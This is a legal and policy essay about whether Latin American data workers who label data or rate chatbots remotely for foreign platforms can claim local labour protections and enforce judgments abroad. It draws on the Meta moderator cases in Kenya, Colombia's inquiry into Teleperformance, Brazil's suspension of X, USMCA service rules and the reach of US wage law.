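Several countries apply their own labour law to work done on their territory. Argentina's Employment Contract Law covers work performed in the country, wherever the parties made the contract. Colombia's labour code applies to all inhabitants, whatever their nationality. Under Chile's Civil Code, Chilean law governs the effects of a contract made abroad for performance in Chile. Under these rules, the student could argue that Colombian law covers her work in Medellín, if she can show that she is an employee.

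Brazil's general rule, in an introductory statute from 1942, is less helpful. It applies the law of the country where the contract was formed, which it treats as the place where the person who made the offer resides. On a labelling platform, the company writes the terms and the worker accepts them, so the rule points towards the company's country. Labour judges have often preferred the law of the place of work. The Superior Labour Court made this a formal precedent but cancelled it in 2012, as judges were increasingly applying the law more favourable to the worker when Brazilian employers sent staff abroad. A chatbot rater who never leaves São Paulo would have strong arguments for Brazilian law, but no single provision in the codes settles the question.

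Uruguay gives employees an unusually broad choice of law. They can choose the law of the place of work, of their own home or of the employer's home, and that law then governs the whole relationship. But article 50 excludes remote work from this choice with the phrase "excepto los de trabajo a distancia" (except those for remote work). Most likely, the ordinary rules then apply, and article 45 lets the parties to an international contract choose its law, which in practice means the platform would choose it.

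| Worker living in Montevideo | Can she sue a foreign company in Uruguay? | Can the contract send her to a foreign court? | Which law governs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee at a workplace in Uruguay | Yes | No | Her choice of the law of the workplace, her home or the employer's home |
| Employee working remotely | Yes | Unclear | Probably the law named in the contract; if none, usually Uruguayan law |
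| Self-employed labeller | Only on a general ground, such as a local branch, or by necessity | Yes, unless the company obtained the clause abusively | The law named in the contract; if none, usually Uruguayan law |
| Courier or driver, employed or self-employed | Yes | Not if it prevents her from seeking redress | The 2025 platform law guarantees minimum rights for work in Uruguay |

An office worker in Montevideo can choose among three laws, while a colleague who does the same job from home may have to accept the one in the contract. The exclusion of remote workers affects the people most likely to have an employer abroad. It may have had a sensible purpose, since remote workers can move between countries and lawmakers may have preferred to deal with them separately.

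Argentina's Congress chose a different solution in its 2020 telework law. Cross-border telework came under the law of the place of work or of the employer's home, whichever was more favourable to the worker. The Argentine scholars De Martinoli and Pereyra (2011) had already examined such telework in *Labor service through the network, international jurisdiction and applicable law*, when Argentine law had no specific rule for it. The 2020 rule covered only employment relationships, so a worker classified as self-employed had to prove she was an employee before she could use it.

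### Rules that a contract cannot displace

Choosing foreign law in a contract does not always remove local protection, because courts still apply domestic rules known as overriding mandatory rules. States reserve this status for rules that serve an important public purpose, such as limits on child labour or basic safety at work.

Under Article 6 of Uruguay's statute, judges directly apply mandatory rules that the state has adopted to carry out social and economic policies, without first asking which country's law governs the contract. They may also apply another country's mandatory rules if the case has relevant links with that country. Separately, Article 5 allows a court to refuse to apply foreign law that seriously and plainly conflicts with fundamental principles, including constitutional and human rights.

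If a remote employee in Montevideo has a contract that names Dutch law, the judge might use Dutch law to interpret the notice period but still apply Uruguay's minimum wage. This would matter most if the chosen country limited its minimum wage to work done on its territory, because the employee could otherwise fall outside the wage laws of both countries.

The statute does not list the rules that have this force. Minimum wages and limits on working hours are likely to qualify because the state sets them for everyone who works there as an employee. A bonus scheme is unlikely to qualify if the parties could have changed it under domestic law. The judge has to look at each rule and its purpose, so both sides remain uncertain until judgment.

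An overriding rule also helps only the people it covers. Uruguay's 2025 platform law protects only couriers and drivers, so it cannot help a labeller. Likewise, a minimum wage for employees does not help someone the court treats as an independent business. Legislators could solve this by giving data workers rights that do not depend on employment, such as payment for work that the client keeps, and by stating that contracts cannot exclude those rights.

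### Proving employment before reaching a court

Many of the protective rules apply only to employees, but a platform worker usually has to sue to be recognised as one. If the judge accepts the contract's description of her as self-employed, the clause naming Amsterdam binds her, and the local labour court never hears her evidence that she was an employee. The wording of the contract then determines the outcome, even though labour law would allow a court to examine how she actually worked.

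The company can also argue that the law named in the contract should decide whether the worker is an employee. Article 10 of Uruguay's statute gives this some support, since it applies to each preliminary question the law that governs that question. But a Uruguayan judge deciding what "contratos de trabajo" (employment contracts) means in article 59 is interpreting a Uruguayan statute and has good reason to use Uruguay's own concept of employment.

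Courts can avoid circular reasoning by accepting the worker's account only to decide jurisdiction. Brazilian judges generally decide which court has jurisdiction based on the claim as the claimant presents it, and leave the facts to be tested at trial. Brazil's Constitution also gives labour courts authority over work relationships, a wider term than employment, although the Supreme Court has sent some disputes over commercial contracts to the ordinary courts.

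The drawback is that a genuine freelancer could bring a foreign client before a local labour court by calling herself an employee. A translator in Santiago who disputes one invoice with a publisher in Toronto should probably not be able to do that. Judges can reduce the risk by asking for some early evidence of control, such as the platform's instructions, screenshots of its monitoring software or a record of full-time work over several months. If they ask for too much, employees would again be shut out, because the platform holds most of the records.

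Legislators can also write jurisdiction rules that don't depend on employment status. Uruguay's 2025 platform law does this by opening the local courts to couriers and drivers domiciled in the country, whatever their status. Judges can instead follow Heller and examine whether the clause leaves the worker any realistic way to get a decision. Under either approach, the worker doesn't have to prove she is an employee before a court will hear her claim.

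### The content moderators who sued Meta in Kenya

The most important litigation about data work in a host state comes from Nairobi, where Meta used an outsourcing firm, Sama, to review Facebook content for African countries. Sama recruited Daniel Motaung from South Africa in 2019. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, the claim alleges that job advertisements used titles such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants about disturbing material. Motaung was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. Sama dismissed him soon after he tried to form a union, and says it did so because he bullied and coerced colleagues.

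In May 2022 Motaung sued Sama and two Meta companies, one American and one Irish, for violating constitutional rights. In January 2023 Meta decided to close the Nairobi operation, eliminating more than 200 jobs. In March, 183 moderators filed a second case over their dismissal, alleging that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

In both cases, Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not registered or doing business in Kenya, and that Sama was the moderators' only employer. The second argument relied on the contracts, much as the developer above the worker in Recife would rely on its contract with the platform.

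In February 2023 the labour court refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case. Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, suggests that Meta's extensive business in Kenya partly persuaded the judge. In the passage that the Court of Appeal later quoted, the judge gave a narrower reason. Motaung had not obtained permission to serve (formally deliver) the claim on companies abroad, and the judge thought it fair to give him a chance to correct this. He obtained permission in January 2024, twenty months after filing the case.

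In the second case, a judge ruled in April 2023 that it did not matter whether the alleged violations happened in a physical or virtual space within the court's jurisdiction. In an interim ruling, the court then called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked with Facebook's own software. This finding was provisional, but it resembles Prassl and Risak's functional concept of the employer, which is based on who exercises control. Mediation began in August and failed, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

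In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals on 20 September 2024, mostly for procedural reasons. The judges said that evidence and a full hearing were needed to decide whether Meta does business in Kenya, whether an online business is present wherever people can use it, and whether Meta employed the moderators, because these are questions of fact. Meta had filed no sworn statement to support its objections, and the judges added that such a statement would not have been enough to settle them early.

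As news reports often say, the ruling means Meta can be sued in Kenya. The company must remain in the cases and answer them at trial, but the court did not find that Meta employed anyone in Nairobi or broke Kenyan law.

The cases had moved little by the end of 2026. Justice Nduma Nderi was due to rule in both on 12 February, but the court postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the human rights organisation The Oversight Lab was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing in November. Thirty former moderators have also sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

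A related case over hate speech in Ethiopia dealt more directly with a contract that named a foreign court. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute sued Meta for amplifying posts that allegedly led to violence. Meta argued that Facebook's terms of service sent such disputes to the United States. The High Court kept the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants sued, according to Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. The court kept jurisdiction even though Sama stopped the work three months later, so closing a site after being sued may not help a company avoid the local courts. However, the claimants were not moderators, and the contract was a social network's terms of service.

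### How far the Kenyan rulings help Latin American workers

Kenyan rulings do not bind Latin American judges, but they offer a useful method for the early stages of a case. A judge can keep the lead firm in the proceedings until there is evidence about who set the targets, supplied the software and decided to end the work. Removing the firm at the start because the employment contract does not name it would decide the central dispute without a trial.

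Some Latin American workers resemble the moderators in Nairobi much more closely than others do. Annotators at an Argentine outsourcing firm also have a local employer, an office and colleagues who can act as witnesses. They could sue the firm and try to join its foreign client as a second defendant. The worker in Recife has no local firm to sue, and there is no labelling centre there to connect the platform to Brazil.

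A worker in Recife could borrow an argument from Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer for content moderators suing Meta in Kenya, who told the Court of Appeal there that a company can do business in a country without an office. Mutemi cited an Australian judgment against Valve, a US games company with many Australian customers, and pointed out that Meta earns money from Kenyan users and pays a digital tax in Kenya. A labelling platform could answer that it has no customers in Recife. The worker would then have to persuade the court that regularly buying labour from residents also counts as doing business in the country. That seems reasonable, particularly if the platform recruits in Portuguese and runs projects open only to Brazilians. But the Kenyan judges left the question for trial even in Meta's case, where the argument is easier because Meta has users in the country.

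The moderators also brought constitutional claims, which do not depend entirely on a contract. Colombia has a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights, the *acción de tutela*, which people can use against a private party if they are subordinate to it or defenceless against it. The student in Medellín might try it if Toloka closed her account and refused to explain why. It would be a poor way to collect US$60, because judges generally expect people to pursue ordinary debts in ordinary courts, and she would still need to have the order enforced against a company in Amsterdam.

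No Latin American court appears to have published a ruling on a data worker's claim against a foreign platform. The region's platform judgments concern drivers and couriers. In Uruguay, a platform worker won a final judgment in a case that lawyers cite to show that judges can use ILO recommendations to fill gaps in domestic legislation. That could help a labeller prove employment, but transport platforms obviously do business locally, and courts in those cases do not have to decide where work done through a server abroad takes place.

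Without rulings on remote labelling, statements about how a court would treat it, including the most likely reading of Uruguay's exception, are predictions. The lack of rulings does not show that the claims would fail, because workers with small claims have good reasons to give up long before a judge considers jurisdiction.

A promising first case would involve someone who worked most of the week for one vendor, used its monitoring software and can prove it. In Montevideo, she could rely on article 59 to bring the claim and ask the judge to apply Uruguay's minimum wage as an overriding rule. In Brazil, labour prosecutors can bring collective actions in their own name, so they could present evidence from hundreds of chatbot raters without each rater risking an account over a few dollars. A group claim would also justify the cost of translating documents and serving them on a company abroad,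 which took Motaung's lawyers most of two years.

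## Why inspections and judgments stop at the border

Suppose the worker in Recife who outlines pedestrians establishes that her flat is legally her place of work, that the platform is her employer, and that it owes her the Brazilian minimum wage. To get the money, she still needs an inspector to make the company pay, or a judge to order payment and someone to collect it, but the company, its records and its bank accounts are all in California.

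### What an inspector can reach

Labour inspection developed around physical workplaces. The ILO's Convention 81 of 1947, which Brazil, Argentina and Colombia have ratified, gives inspectors the right to enter a workplace without notice, question the people there and demand the records that employers must keep. An inspector could do all of this in a morning at an outsourcing firm in Argentina. But when a data worker in Recife complains, the workplace is a room with a laptop, and the worker is the only person there to question.

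The inspector could write to the platform for the worker's records but could not compel an answer. Under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, which binds both Brazil and the United States, a court in one country can ask the authorities of the other to collect evidence for a civil case, but an inspector without a court case cannot use it. A US federal statute also lets people involved in foreign court proceedings ask a US judge to order a company there to hand over documents, though the worker would need a US lawyer to apply.

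Fines are even harder to enforce abroad than requests for records. US courts have traditionally refused to enforce another country's taxes, fines and penalties, so a Californian court would not collect a fine that a Brazilian inspector imposed on the platform. US courts are more likely to enforce an order for unpaid wages because the money belongs to the worker.

Inspectorates in the region struggle with their domestic work too. The US Department of Labor's *CTPA Second Periodic Review Statement* (2021), written under the trade agreement between the United States and Colombia, reports that by January 2018 Colombia had put a computerised inspection system in all of its labour ministry's regional offices and had taken steps to address high turnover among inspectors. Turnover would be especially damaging in data work, where inspectors have to learn how a platform allocates tasks before they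 know what to ask for. Garavaglia's *Conferencia Internacional del Trabajo 2025 y su impacto en América Latina* (2025) lists limited inspection as an obstacle even in countries that have passed platform laws, and adds that many platforms have no legal representation in the region.

An inspector may do better with records that are already in the country. Payment companies and banks have records of what a worker received, and tax authorities are starting to collect this information too. According to KPMG (2026), intermediary platforms in Mexico must tell the tax authority each month the names, tax numbers and residence of the people who sell goods or services through them, even if no payment has gone through. If this rule covers labelling platforms, Mexico's labour ministry could find out who works for them without requesting the information from California. It is uncertain whether the rule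 covers them, because the legislators had online marketplaces in mind.

### Colombia's inquiry into TikTok's moderators

Inspection works better when data workers have a local employer, as an investigation in Colombia showed. The Paris-based outsourcing company Teleperformance had more than 42,000 workers there, a small fraction of whom moderated videos for TikTok. In October 2022, TIME and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported that moderators earned as little as US$10 a day, had to watch videos of murder and child abuse, and faced intimidation when they tried to unionise. The labour ministry's notice opening an investigation is dated six days after the report.

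Teleperformance had much to lose in Colombia and on the stock market. Its shares lost more than a third of their value on the day news of the probe spread, according to *French firm Teleperformance to meet Colombian govt after probe* (Portala and Kartit, 2022). In December, Teleperformance (2022) published a review by the audit firm Bureau Veritas, which had found nothing to suggest that the company failed to respect labour or human rights in Colombia. That month it also signed a worldwide agreement on union rights with UNI Global Union, an international federation.

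The Colombian version followed in April 2023. It gives the union Utraclaro access to workers on the job and digital access to those who work from home, and the company promised not to discriminate against union members. In UNI Global Union's *Joint Statement* (2023), the parties thank Edwin Palma Egea, the vice-minister for labour relations and inspection, for mediating. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Teleperformance signs 'historic agreement' allowing Colombian workers to unionise* (2023) reports that the company had earlier brought a legal claim against a Colombian union, which UNI described as intimidation. Digital access is a real gain for people who moderate videos alone at home, since a union can't hand them leaflets at a workplace gate.

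The ministry used its investigation to obtain a deal. The public record of the deal contains no ruling on the moderators' conditions, and the joint statement mentions no fine. When officials visited again to check conditions, Teleperformance's *MinTrabajo pide anticipar la reducción de la jornada laboral en Colombia* (2024), a company press release, quoted Palma praising the company for giving more than half its staff a 42-hour week ahead of the legal deadline. A company press release would be unlikely to mention a sanction. But some of the worst work had continued after the investigation opened. The Star's *TikTok's moderators still review child abuse despite vow to exit* (2023) reported in March 2023 that moderators were still seeing material the company had said it would stop handling.

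Nearshore Americas, an outsourcing trade publication, concluded that publicity would keep Colombian call centres in order and that the ministry's investigations would not. Publicity and investigation are hard to separate here, because news of the investigation sent Teleperformance's shares down. Investors did go to court over the affair, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Class action suit launched over Teleperformance working conditions* (2023) describes their group claim that the company had misled shareholders about how it treated moderators.

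The investigation was into Teleperformance, TikTok's contractor, and TikTok was not a party to the union agreement. Colombia could put pressure on Teleperformance because the company had tens of thousands of employees there, whose work for clients in nearly 30 countries brought in about 90% of the local company's billing. An open labelling platform with 40,000 Colombian users would have no comparable operation in the country to protect.

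### Serving papers on a company abroad

Labour inspectors have no local employer to inspect, so the worker in Recife has to go to court. Her first step is to serve the claim on the platform, because a company that never received proper notice can have the judgment set aside or resist its enforcement in its own country.

Countries do not normally let foreign court officials deliver papers on their territory, so requests for delivery go through official channels. Under the Hague Service Convention of 1965, each state names a central authority to receive requests and arrange delivery. Brazil, Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela are parties, as are the United States and the Netherlands. Chile is not, but it and the United States belong to the inter-American convention on letters rogatory, which are formal requests from one country's court to another's. The claim and its attachments generally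 have to be in the receiving country's language, so the worker in Recife would need a translation from Portuguese.

These procedures are not difficult for a bank suing over a shipment, but they can stop a small claim. In a Brazilian Supreme Court vote on the social network X, Moraes (2024) quoted a company law commentary in which Alfredo de Assis Gonçalves Neto writes that the difficulties of letters rogatory often make lawsuits unviable. The commentary dates from 2008, and Brazil joined the Hague convention in 2019, so the procedure may now be easier. Getting permission to serve Meta abroad also slowed the Kenyan moderators' case.

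### Taking a judgment to California or Amsterdam

Once served, a platform with no assets in Brazil has good reason to stay away from the Brazilian court. If it defends the case on the merits, it accepts the court's authority and will find it hard to deny that authority later. If it stays away, the court can decide without it, but the platform can still raise its objections when the worker asks an American judge to enforce the judgment.

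No treaty obliges the United States to recognise Brazilian judgments. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 was meant to fill this gap worldwide, but the United States has signed without ratifying, and Brazil and Colombia have not joined. An inter-American convention of 1979 expressly covers labour judgments and binds Brazil, Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay, among others, but not the United States. It would help a Brazilian with a judgment against an Argentine company, but data workers rarely have judgments of that kind.

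Recognition in the United States therefore depends on state law, which is more favourable to foreign judgments than the lack of a treaty suggests. Most states, including California, have adopted one of two model statutes on foreign money judgments. Under California's version, the court does not retry the case. It recognises a final and enforceable foreign money judgment unless the defendant proves a ground for refusal, and the worker can then collect on it as if a Californian court had issued it.

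Three of the grounds for refusing to enforce a foreign judgment matter to data workers. A Californian judge must refuse if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the company, and may refuse if the company did not get notice in time to defend itself or if the lawsuit broke an agreement to resolve the dispute elsewhere. A judge in San Francisco can therefore refuse to enforce a worker's judgment because of the dispute clause in her contract, even if a judge in Recife ignored that clause as void under Brazilian labour law. The statute also does not cover fines and penalties, so her lawyer should ask the Brazilian court to state the unpaid wages separately from any punitive sum.

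Jurisdiction will probably be the main dispute. Under the statute, a foreign court has jurisdiction if the company had an office in that country and the claim arose from that office's business, or if the company had agreed in advance to be sued there. Neither was true of the platform in Brazil. The worker would have to argue that the platform deliberately recruited Brazilians, set a Brazilian rate and dealt with her for months. American judges know this kind of argument from domestic cases, but it is uncertain whether they would consider buying labour online enough.

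The student in Medellín would have to take a Colombian judgment against Toloka to Amsterdam to enforce it. Without a treaty, Dutch courts generally give effect to a foreign judgment if the foreign court had an internationally accepted basis for jurisdiction, the procedure was fair, and the result does not conflict with Dutch public policy or an earlier decision. A worker in Montevideo has a better route because the Hague Judgments Convention, which covers employment contracts, has applied between Uruguay and the European Union since October 2024. But the convention also lets a court refuse a judgment when the parties had agreed to sue elsewhere, and Toloka's terms name the Amsterdam courts. She could win in Uruguay on the ground that this clause was abusive and still have to argue the point again in the Netherlands.

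### What a US$240 claim is worth

All these steps cost roughly the same for one worker as for five hundred. In a hypothetical case, a platform owes each worker US$240, a little over two months of average data-work earnings in the Brazilian survey, and the chance of winning and then collecting is 30%. The group shares US$20,000 in costs, such as lawyers in two countries, translation and service of process, and gathering evidence costs another US$20 per claimant.

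One claim has an expected value of 0.3 × 240 = US$72, so it isn't worth spending US$20,020 to pursue it alone. Each additional claimant adds US$72 in expected value and US$20 in costs, so a group needs at least 385 people (20,000 ÷ 52) to break even.

Reported amounts can replace the claim sizes. In the online petition *Stop Outlier AI Scale AI from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, a worker says the company closed an account holding US$170 in earnings. The Standard's *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* quotes a worker who lost access to a balance of US$45. We can't tell from these two individual complaints what amount is typical.

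| Assumption changed | Expected value of one claim | Claimants needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | US$72 | 385 |
| Claim of US$170 | US$51 | 646 |
| Claim of US$45 | US$13.50 | No number is enough |
| 10% chance of success | US$24 | 5,000 |
| 60% chance of success | US$144 | 162 |
| Shared costs of US$40,000 | US$72 | 770 |

The smallest claims are never worth bringing, since each one costs more to document than it is likely to recover. The student's US$60 claim is one of these, with an expected value of US$18. The US$20,000 figure is the least certain and may well be too low, since the arbitration fees in the Canadian Uber case would have used up most of it before any legal fees.

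A group of 385 would break even on average, but it would spend US$27,700 and lose all of it seven times out of ten. A lawyer who took on that risk for 30% of the winnings would expect US$21.60 per claim, only US$1.60 more than the cost of adding it. The lawyer would therefore need 12,500 claimants to break even. Confidential projects make it hard to find even 385, and many US contracts ban group claims.

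If a public body such as Brazil's labour prosecutors brought the case and the state paid the shared costs, each worker would risk US$20 for an expected US$72, and any claim above about US$67 would be worth making. Better odds of collecting would help almost as much, and those odds depend on whether the company has assets the court can reach.

### Requiring a representative in the country

A state can spare claimants from having to serve court papers abroad by requiring platforms to appoint a local representative with authority to accept them. If Brazil required this, a worker in Recife could serve her claim within the country, and the company could no longer say that it had not heard of the case.

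Brazil has used this power against companies much larger than any labelling platform. In August 2024, X announced it was closing its Brazilian subsidiary in a dispute over orders to block accounts. Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court judge in charge of the case, ordered the network suspended nationwide. Zanin (2024), another judge on the panel, reproduces the terms, under which the suspension would last until X obeyed the court's orders, paid its fines and named a representative in Brazil. Anyone who used technical means to get round the block faced a fine of R$50,000 a day.

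Moraes relied partly on the Civil Code, which requires a foreign company to get government authorisation to operate in Brazil and, under article 1.138, to keep a representative there with power to settle any matter and receive court papers. He treated the closure of the subsidiary as a way of continuing to disobey the courts, and noted that the company's legal representatives had disappeared when officials tried to notify them.

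X gave in after about six weeks. The court froze money belonging to X and to Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet company, and moved R$18.35 million from their accounts to the treasury, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). X named a Brazilian lawyer as its representative in late September, DW reported, and eventually paid US$5.2 million in fines, according to Sahmkow's *Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk's X* (2024). Telegram also lost access to Brazil, more briefly, in 2022 for having no representative, and returned after naming one, according to Congresso em Foco's *1ª Turma do STF decide nesta segunda se mantém ou derruba suspensão*.

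The Supremo Tribunal Federal has since made it a general rule that foreign internet providers active in Brazil must keep a legal representative there so that judgments can be enforced. It did so in a 2025 decision on liability for what users post, summarised in the court's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*. A labour court could cite that reasoning, but it would first have to decide that a labelling site is active in Brazil.

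These cases show that a Latin American state can make a foreign internet company appoint a local representative. They worked because the companies had local interests. X had between 20 and 40 million Brazilian users, advertising income and a sister company with money in the country. Meta also had local users when Colombia's Constitutional Court, in a case over a deleted account, ordered it to publish a report within six months. Meta published the orders in *Colombian Constitutional Court*, on its transparency site. This is less encouraging for data workers, because a labelling platform's users are its workers. Blocking the site would cut off their income at once, while the platform could send the tasks to another country.

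### Reaching clients and payments

Courts and inspectors can reach local clients more easily than foreign platforms. Brazilian law makes a company that outsources a service liable for the workers' labour claims if the contractor does not pay. A Brazilian bank that ordered chatbot conversations through a US platform might fall under this rule if the court saw the platform as a contractor and the workers as its employees. The rule would cover only part of the market, because many of the region's web-based workers have clients abroad.

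If the same bank still owed the platform for the work, a court could also order it to pay the workers out of that debt. The court would need no help from California, and nobody would lose access to the site.

Payment services are another point of control, and platforms have already benefited from it. Kenyan workers on Remotasks were paid through AirTM, an online wallet. *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) collects testimony from workers who lost money. They say that AirTM froze their accounts from December 2023, told them the funds had been improperly obtained, and returned the money to Remotasks. Okinyi is an organiser and former Remotasks worker. The testimony shows that a wallet company can reverse payments to a whole group of workers. A court with authority over the wallet company could similarly have it hold the platform's balance until the platform answered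 a claim. Seizing new payments would be a mistake, since most of that money is other workers' pay.

Mexico has gone furthest in using access and payments together, though for tax rather than labour. Foreign digital providers must register, appoint a legal representative and collect value added tax, and the tax authority can block those that do not comply. By 28 February 2026, 277 had registered, according to VATupdate's *Mexico Updates Digital Services Tax Rules* (2026). The government has chosen not to make the same demand of foreign companies that employ its residents online, so technology does not explain the whole gap between tax and labour enforcement. But labour rules would be harder to enforce this way, because most of the companies covered by the tax rules want to sell to Mexicans, and labour rules would lack that advantage.

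### What trade agreements allow

Mexico has less freedom than Brazil to require foreign service suppliers to have a local presence, because of its trade agreement with the United States and Canada, the USMCA. Article 15.6, published in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, bars each party from making a service supplier from another party set up a representative office or an enterprise, or be resident, as a condition for supplying a service across the border. Chile and Colombia have accepted similar clauses in their own agreements with the United States. Brazil has no free-trade agreement with the United States.

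A law requiring every US labelling platform to open an office in Mexico City would probably breach article 15.6 if the platforms count as suppliers, which the chapter protects. Mexico could argue that the platform is a buyer, because it buys labels from the woman in Guadalajara. The platform would answer that it also supplies a service to her by finding her work. This would be consistent with how platforms describe themselves when someone calls them employers.

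A narrower law that only required companies to name a Mexican lawyer to accept court papers could avoid this dispute. Naming a lawyer is not the same as running an office or living in the country, and Mexico's tax rules already require a legal representative. A dispute panel might still see the duty as a disguised local presence requirement, but the wording of article 15.6 gives Mexico a good defence. The chapter's exception for existing laws listed in an annex would not cover a new law. The paragraph on employment would not help much either, since it deals with foreign nationals who seek jobs in another member country.

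Blocking a site is riskier. The Wilson Center's *USMCA Data and Digital Trade Provisions* argues that Mexico's power to block digital companies over tax most likely breaches the rules on equal treatment and on access to networks, though it found no evidence that the US or Canadian government had raised the matter. Thomson Reuters has similar doubts about Mexico's newer tax measures. The USMCA is more permissive on payments, since Article 15.12 lets a country stop or delay a transfer to secure compliance with a judgment, as long as it applies its laws fairly and without discrimination.

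USMCA's digital trade chapter limits what Mexico can demand to see. Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) criticises article 19.16 for restricting governments' access to source code and algorithms. The article makes an exception for a regulator or court that needs the code for a specific investigation or case, so an inspector looking into one worker's closed account could ask for it. A general duty to open the code to auditors would be easier to challenge. The chapter also bars countries from requiring companies to keep servers locally, which would make it difficult for Mexico to copy Uruguay's rule on accident databases.

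These terms could change. The United States declined to renew the agreement in its current form on 1 July 2026. According to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, this triggered annual reviews until 2036, while the existing obligations stay in force. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours open digital markets, wants the United States to use the reviews to improve the agreement, and criticises rules that target large technology firms in *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026). Mexico would find it easier to write a rule on representatives before such a negotiation than after one that goes against it.

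### When the platform leaves

A platform's strongest response to any of these measures is to close its workers' accounts in the country. Remotasks did this in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. Many workers found out when they tried to log in, according to Gold's summary of an investigation by the news site Rest of World. Remotasks also blocked new sign-ups in Thailand, India, Poland and Vietnam. The exit email that The Kenya Times printed gave a closing date of 8 March and promised payment for completed work.

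The company and the workers disagree about whether that promise was kept. Kenya's Data Labelers Association told AFP that it was considering legal action over unpaid earnings, while Remotasks's parent company, Scale AI, said it had paid for all completed tasks and had closed accounts that broke its rules. Workers with disputed balances had lost the accounts they would have used to contest them.

The evidence does not support the frequent use of Remotasks as a warning to governments that want to regulate. A spokesperson attributed the closures to "enhanced security protocols", and none of these reports links them to a labour law. Poland, an EU member with a full labour code, lost only new sign-ups, while Pakistan lost the service entirely. The trade in borrowed accounts is at least as plausible a cause, since a client who cares about security wants to know who is doing the work. Closing the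 platform in a country does not end that trade. AlgorithmWatch later found a WhatsApp group called "Remotask Accounts", and workers who move to such accounts have even less access to any court.

*Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, by the labour rights organisation Equidem, reports that more than 1,100 people lost their jobs at Sama in Nairobi after Meta ended its contracts there, as the moderators' lawsuits moved towards trial. Equidem calls this an evasion of accountability. The timing looks suspicious, but companies also end contracts for ordinary commercial reasons, and the timing alone cannot show why Meta ended these. Whatever the reason, the layoffs may discourage other workers from suing a client.

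The Remotasks closures show how cheaply a platform can leave a country when it has no lease to break and no redundancy pay to negotiate. Appointing a local agent to accept court papers costs so little that few platforms should leave over such a requirement. But the agent would not hold the platform's money, so a worker who wins a case after the platform has left would still have to look for assets in California.

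A deposit would protect workers better against a sudden exit. Before recruiting in the country, each platform would lodge a sum with a local bank or insurer, perhaps equal to a month of its workers' pay there, and unpaid workers could claim on it after the accounts closed. The USMCA's services chapter does not prohibit required bonds but subjects them to its rules on equal treatment, so Mexico could require a deposit if domestic platforms had to pay on the same terms. The deposit would tie up capital, which would be hardest for small platforms. Platforms could also refuse to pay and keep recruiting online, and the government would then have to decide whether to block them.

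## What United States and European labour law offers workers abroad

A worker in Latin America could avoid most of the trouble of enforcing a judgment abroad by suing where the company keeps its money. A court in San Francisco can order Scale AI to hand over records and can seize its bank balance, and a court in Amsterdam can do the same to Toloka. But she also needs a law that gives her a claim. US wage law excludes her almost completely, and the European Union's new law on platform work covers only people who work inside the Union, though older European rules may offer her more.

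### Why US wage law stops at the border

US courts presume that a federal statute is not extraterritorial, meaning that it does not apply to conduct outside the United States, unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In an early labour case on this point, according to the case report on the legal website Justia, contractors hired an American in 1942 to cook on construction projects in Iraq and Iran for US$60 a week. He often worked more than eight hours a day, sued for overtime under a federal statute called the Eight Hour Law, and won before a New York jury. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled against him because it found no sign that Congress had considered working conditions in other countries.

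Judges now apply the presumption in two steps. They first look for a clear indication that the statute applies abroad. If they find none, they ask whether the conduct the statute mainly targets took place in the United States. A chatbot rater in Bogotá could argue under the second step that the statute covers her, because the company set her rate, and refused to raise it, in California.

*Public Law 85-231* (1957) ruled out that argument for wages. It amended the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum pay and overtime, by adding what is now section 213(f) of title 29 of the US Code. Under that section, the rules on minimum wages, overtime, record-keeping and child labour do not cover an employee who spends the workweek in "a workplace within a foreign country". Nine years earlier the Supreme Court had applied the Act to a US military base in Bermuda, so Congress was dealing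 with bases and building contractors and could not have had online work in mind.

The wording still disadvantages the rater, because treating her flat as her workplace brings her under Colombian law but excludes her from the US federal minimum wage.

The exclusion has some limits. According to the official interpretation in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 29. Labor § 29.77*, the Act protects someone for a whole week if they do part of that week's covered work in a US state, wherever they do the rest. A rater with employee status who spent Monday at a training session in Miami and the other four days working at home in Bogotá could therefore claim the federal minimum wage for all five. Employers can contest such claims in part. In *Goodly v. Check-6, Inc*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Oklahoma, the employer argued that the exclusion covered some workers'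 overtime claims "in whole or in part". Section 213(f) also does not mention the Act's ban on punishing workers who complain, and a federal judge has relied on that omission to reject an employer's argument that the exclusion bars retaliation claims.

Other US employment laws do cover some workers abroad. The lawyer Erika Collins told SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, that federal bans on discrimination protect US citizens who work for US companies overseas, while laws on wages, family leave, union rights and workplace safety do not apply there. State employment laws generally do not apply abroad either. Congress extended the main discrimination statute to work overseas in 1991, within months of a Supreme Court ruling that it applied only inside the United States. Congress can therefore act quickly when it wants a labour rule to apply abroad, but this extension covers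 only US citizens, which excludes nearly everyone who does data work in Colombia.

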